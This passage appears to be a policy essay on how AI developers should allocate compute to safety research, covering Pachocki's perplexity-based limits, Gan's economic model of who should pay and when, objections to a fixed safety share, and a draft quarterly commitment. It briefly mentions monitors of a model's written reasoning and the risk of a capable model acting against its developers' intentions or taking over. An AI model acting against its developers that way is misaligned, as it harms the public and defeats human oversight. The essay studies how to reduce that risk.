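On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to pass a certain score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by inventing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at around 0.68–0.70 but can't say what they will be.

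PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he left open who would verify the milestone. A perplexity limit would also barely register progress made after pretraining, a weakness Pachocki himself lists. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because most of the progress between them came after pretraining.

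These proposals could still draw money to safety work indirectly. As with the pauses earlier in 2026, managers have more reason to pay for safeguards when progress depends on meeting a standard. Pachocki's milestone and Amodei's power to block training would both create that incentive, but the 60–90 day wait would end whether or not the developer met a standard.

### Gan's model: who should pay, and when

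Reserving a minimum share for safety also requires deciding which other use of compute should shrink. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to determine which. It covers 18 months, from when AI can do all the work of writing software to when it outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The modeled company's compute doubles every six months. The company starts with the split described earlier, using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers.

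Each use of compute has a different effect:

- Capability research brings the next advance sooner, with diminishing returns. Halving its share slows progress by about 29 percent, not by half, and delays the end of the period by about four months.
- Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of this learning happens without any dedicated compute, for example by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share speeds up learning as a whole by only about a fifth.
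- Customers get services, which are worth more as models improve.

Some of the danger that people permanently lose control of AI builds up over time, because a capable model has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. The rest comes with each advance in capability, however slowly the company makes it.

A regulator chooses the split that minimises the total probability of catastrophe, within two limits. Gan caps the service customers can lose at 11.5 percent of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. No advance can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the company.

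In Gan's baseline, each unit of compute moved to safety removes about 25 percent more danger if it comes from capability research rather than from customers. This is because taking compute from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any advance. But slowing capability research also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research gives up when the period ends.

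Which source is better depends on how much customers lose from that wait. If customers could immediately use all the chips that become free, they would lose about 68 percent more in services when a unit is taken from capability research than when it is taken from them directly. That outweighs the 25 percent advantage, so the compute should come from customers. If customers couldn't use any of the freed chips, taking the unit from research would lose them about 6 percent less and also remove more danger, so the compute should come from research. In the baseline, customers are the better source if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the company's compute once the period ends.

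The regulator also chooses when to spend the safety compute. The table shows Gan's results when all the extra compute comes from customers and they lose the full 11.5 percent.

| Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe if it starts at 75% | If it starts at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| High at first, then falling | 51% | 14% |

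In the best schedule Gan found, safety starts with more than a third of all compute. Its share then falls in steps, reaching 5 percent when the company is halfway to the final level of capability. Because progress speeds up, Gan's formula puts that halfway point around month 15 of the 18, so "early" covers most of the period. Letting the regulator also cut capability research would lower the 51 percent by less than one point. At this budget, the timing of safety work affects the risk more than who pays for it.

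The best source of compute for safety work may be different for a real company. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it is a cheaper source than customer use, regardless of how much compute customers could use. Gan notes that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below the 64 percent threshold.

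### What the percentages depend on

These results come from a model, and nobody has measured any of the probabilities. The 75 percent comes from AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan chose 25 percent as a lower alternative, based on one group's forecast of an AI takeover by 2100. Changing the starting risk changes the final risk but not the advice about who should pay.

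The assumed value of safety research matters more. AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the beginning and sets the productivity of safety research to match. With that assumption, the best schedule would leave the risk at 51 percent. It would leave the risk at 58 percent if the pause cut it only to 50 percent, and at 43 percent if the pause cut it to 30 percent.

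Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends with the 18 months, because an AI still under control by then can help align its successors. In one test where the danger continues, a constant safety share chosen in advance leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99 percent. The model also assumes that the company obeys the regulator and that everyone can see how it uses its chips. The model is therefore better for comparing ways to spend a given amount of compute than for predicting outcomes.

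### What the model implies about postponing safety work

Safety knowledge can reduce only the danger that is still to come. With everything else in Gan's baseline unchanged, a discovery that halved all later danger would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 50 percent if researchers made it on the first day. The probability would be about 58 percent if they made it when the company was halfway to the final level of capability, and still 75 percent if they made it at the very end. In this model, a growing company's shortfall can therefore matter even if it is small as a share of next year's compute.

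In the model, customers also lose less when the company reserves a given share of its computing power for safety early on, because its AI systems are weaker then and it has fewer chips.

A company's best argument for waiting is that AI will soon make safety researchers far more productive. Gan finds that, if their productivity rises with the models' capability, raising safety's share relative to customers' over time could make sense only if productivity more than triples over the 18 months. That increase is quite possible when AI is improving this fast. The case for giving safety computing power early is also weaker if safety research benefits from the number of chips it has rather than its share of the total, because a growing company has many more chips later. But a company that expects such gains can still set now how much computing power safety will get later.

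### Objections to a fixed share

Companies could meet a minimum by relabelling capability work as safety research. To discourage this, AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the research they count towards the minimum. A company that counted capability research would then pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, with agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design.

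Publication has its own drawbacks. Researchers might keep the company's newest methods out of their experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the results less informative about the newest models. Real capability discoveries would also reach every competitor. The group would therefore start at about 5 percent, low enough to be "fine even if all of it were effectively spent on capabilities", and raise the minimum to around 25 percent if the rule worked. As an alternative to publication, evaluators could sample the job logs.

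A shortage of skilled staff is a stronger objection to a sudden increase in computing power for safety than to a gradual one. If a company gave its safety team six times as many chips tomorrow, many of the chips would sit idle or be used for pointless experiments. But companies' own choices cause part of the shortage. Anthropic found more than 100 people for safety projects once it decided to. The minimum share for safety could rise over several quarters while the company hires and retrains people, and outside researchers could use the computing power that the safety team can't.

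Extra compute may also produce little extra safety knowledge. Gan's model already assumes low returns. Almost tripling safety's share of compute, from 5 to 14.8 percent, speeds up learning by only 36 percent, yet it lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent because the knowledge keeps protecting against later danger. The conclusion would change if returns were much lower. When nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, Gan finds that extra safety compute should come from capability research, however much compute customers could use, because slower progress gives all safety learning more time. Low returns are therefore a reason to slow capability research as well as to add safety compute.

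The most awkward problem is that some safety work also advances capability, so a safety minimum could speed up development of the models it is supposed to make safer. AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 percent of compute it reserves for safety would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research. That would double the effect of the 5 percent it leaves for capability research. A limit on capability research would contain the problem, which a safety minimum would not do by itself.

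Gan's finding that choosing a share in advance sacrifices little does not hold when these side effects are present. Without them, the best fixed share leaves the risk at most 0.15 points higher than the fixed share a regulator would choose with full knowledge of how safety research works, but the side effects can widen that gap to 5.9 points. The gap arises because faster progress reduces the burden on customers, and a regulator who knew this would have reserved more computing power for safety. The finding therefore supports measuring the side effects and adjusting the share, rather than dropping the minimum.

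The last objection is that rivals won't comply. Amodei accepts this objection to voluntary promises, because one careless company could endanger the public even if most others behaved well. A US law would cover American developers but not Chinese ones, which he estimates are six to 12 months behind.

How much this matters depends on how much the rule slows a company down. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50 to about 41 percent of compute delays progress by at most 1.2 months, and taking the compute from customers instead causes no delay. A modest safety minimum would use up little of a 12-month lead. AI Futures Project's full proposal would slow a company much more. By Gan's equations, leaving 5 percent for capability research throughout would delay the end of the period by about 15 months, or 10 if safety work advances capability as much as the group assumes. The group replies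 that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. That is plausible, but relying on it to make up the whole difference would be risky.

### A draft commitment

A developer could adopt the following commitment in December 2026, after adding people's names to the job titles. It includes all five features of a funded promise, plus a schedule, a limit on how far the developer can fall behind, and a penalty.

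- **Amount.** We will use at least 6 percent of our research compute for safety research in the first quarter of 2027, 8 percent in the second, and 10 percent in every quarter from then until the end of 2028.
- **Total.** Research compute means all the chip-hours we don't use to serve customers, minus idle time and repairs. An hour on an older chip counts for less, in proportion to its speed.
- **What counts.** Work that serves safety and capability equally counts as capability work. Routine monitoring and the tests we need for a release don't count as safety research.
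- **Responsible person.** The vice president of compute must supply the hours. The head of safety decides how to use them and offers any that the team can't use to outside safety researchers.
- **Check.** Our embedded evaluator will sample the job logs and publish safety's share within 30 days of the end of each quarter. We can't block publication.
- **Shortfalls.** We can carry forward at most 1 percentage point, for one quarter, and will add it to the next quarter's percentage.
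- **Consequence.** If we miss by more than that, or don't make up a shortfall we carried forward, we will not start or resume any large pretraining run until the evaluator confirms that we have supplied the missing compute.
- **Changes.** We will give a year's public notice before weakening any of these terms.

Suppose the company uses 100 million chip-hours for research in the third quarter of 2027. It must provide 10 million for safety but provides only 9.2 million, so it carries forward a shortfall of 0.8 percentage points. In the fourth quarter, research grows to 130 million chip-hours, and the company must provide 10.8 percent of that, or about 14 million, for safety. Because the company carries forward a percentage rather than a number of hours, the shortfall grows with its research computing, which removes the usual advantage of waiting.

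If the company supplies only 6 million hours in the third quarter, it falls 4 percentage points short and must delay its next large pretraining run. A fine would be a weak substitute. At a hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, the 4 million missing hours would cost $12 million, which Anthropic takes in about every hour and a half. A delayed training run could cost far more. It would also give the managers in charge of the next model a reason to make sure the safety team gets its chips.

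The 10 percent is a starting point for negotiation, and no evidence shows that it is the right figure. The gradual start is compatible with Gan's advice to spend early, because Gan's 18 months begin only when AI can do all the work of writing software. A company that built up its safety research before then could enter that period with trained staff and working methods, though Gan's best schedule would then require a much larger share.

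The penalty also creates a risk that managers, with a training run at stake, will press the evaluator to count doubtful projects as safety work, which is another reason to settle the classification rules in advance. The board could still abandon the commitment. To make that harder, the company could sign the commitment as a contract with an outside body or include it in the safety framework that California law requires the company to follow.

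### The comparison with nuclear decommissioning

US nuclear operators have a similar reason to put off spending. Dismantling a reactor costs hundreds of millions of dollars and earns nothing, and the bill comes due after the plant has stopped selling electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore requires operators to show, while a plant is still earning money, that they will be able to pay. A formula sets a minimum amount, which operators must adjust as costs rise. They can pay in advance, build up a trust fund over time or provide a guarantee. Money in a trust fund must be outside the operator's administrative control, and operators must report on their funding at least every two years.

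A developer could copy the separate fund, the regular reports and the rising minimum. The formula would be harder to copy because engineers know roughly what it takes to dismantle a reactor, but nobody knows how much research would make a highly capable AI system safe.

Money saved for decommissioning is also still useful if the work starts ten years late, but safety research that starts years after a model's release is too late to protect the people who have already been using it. A trust fund could therefore guarantee salaries and cloud computing for outside researchers, but the developer would still have to give its own safety team chips in the promised quarter.
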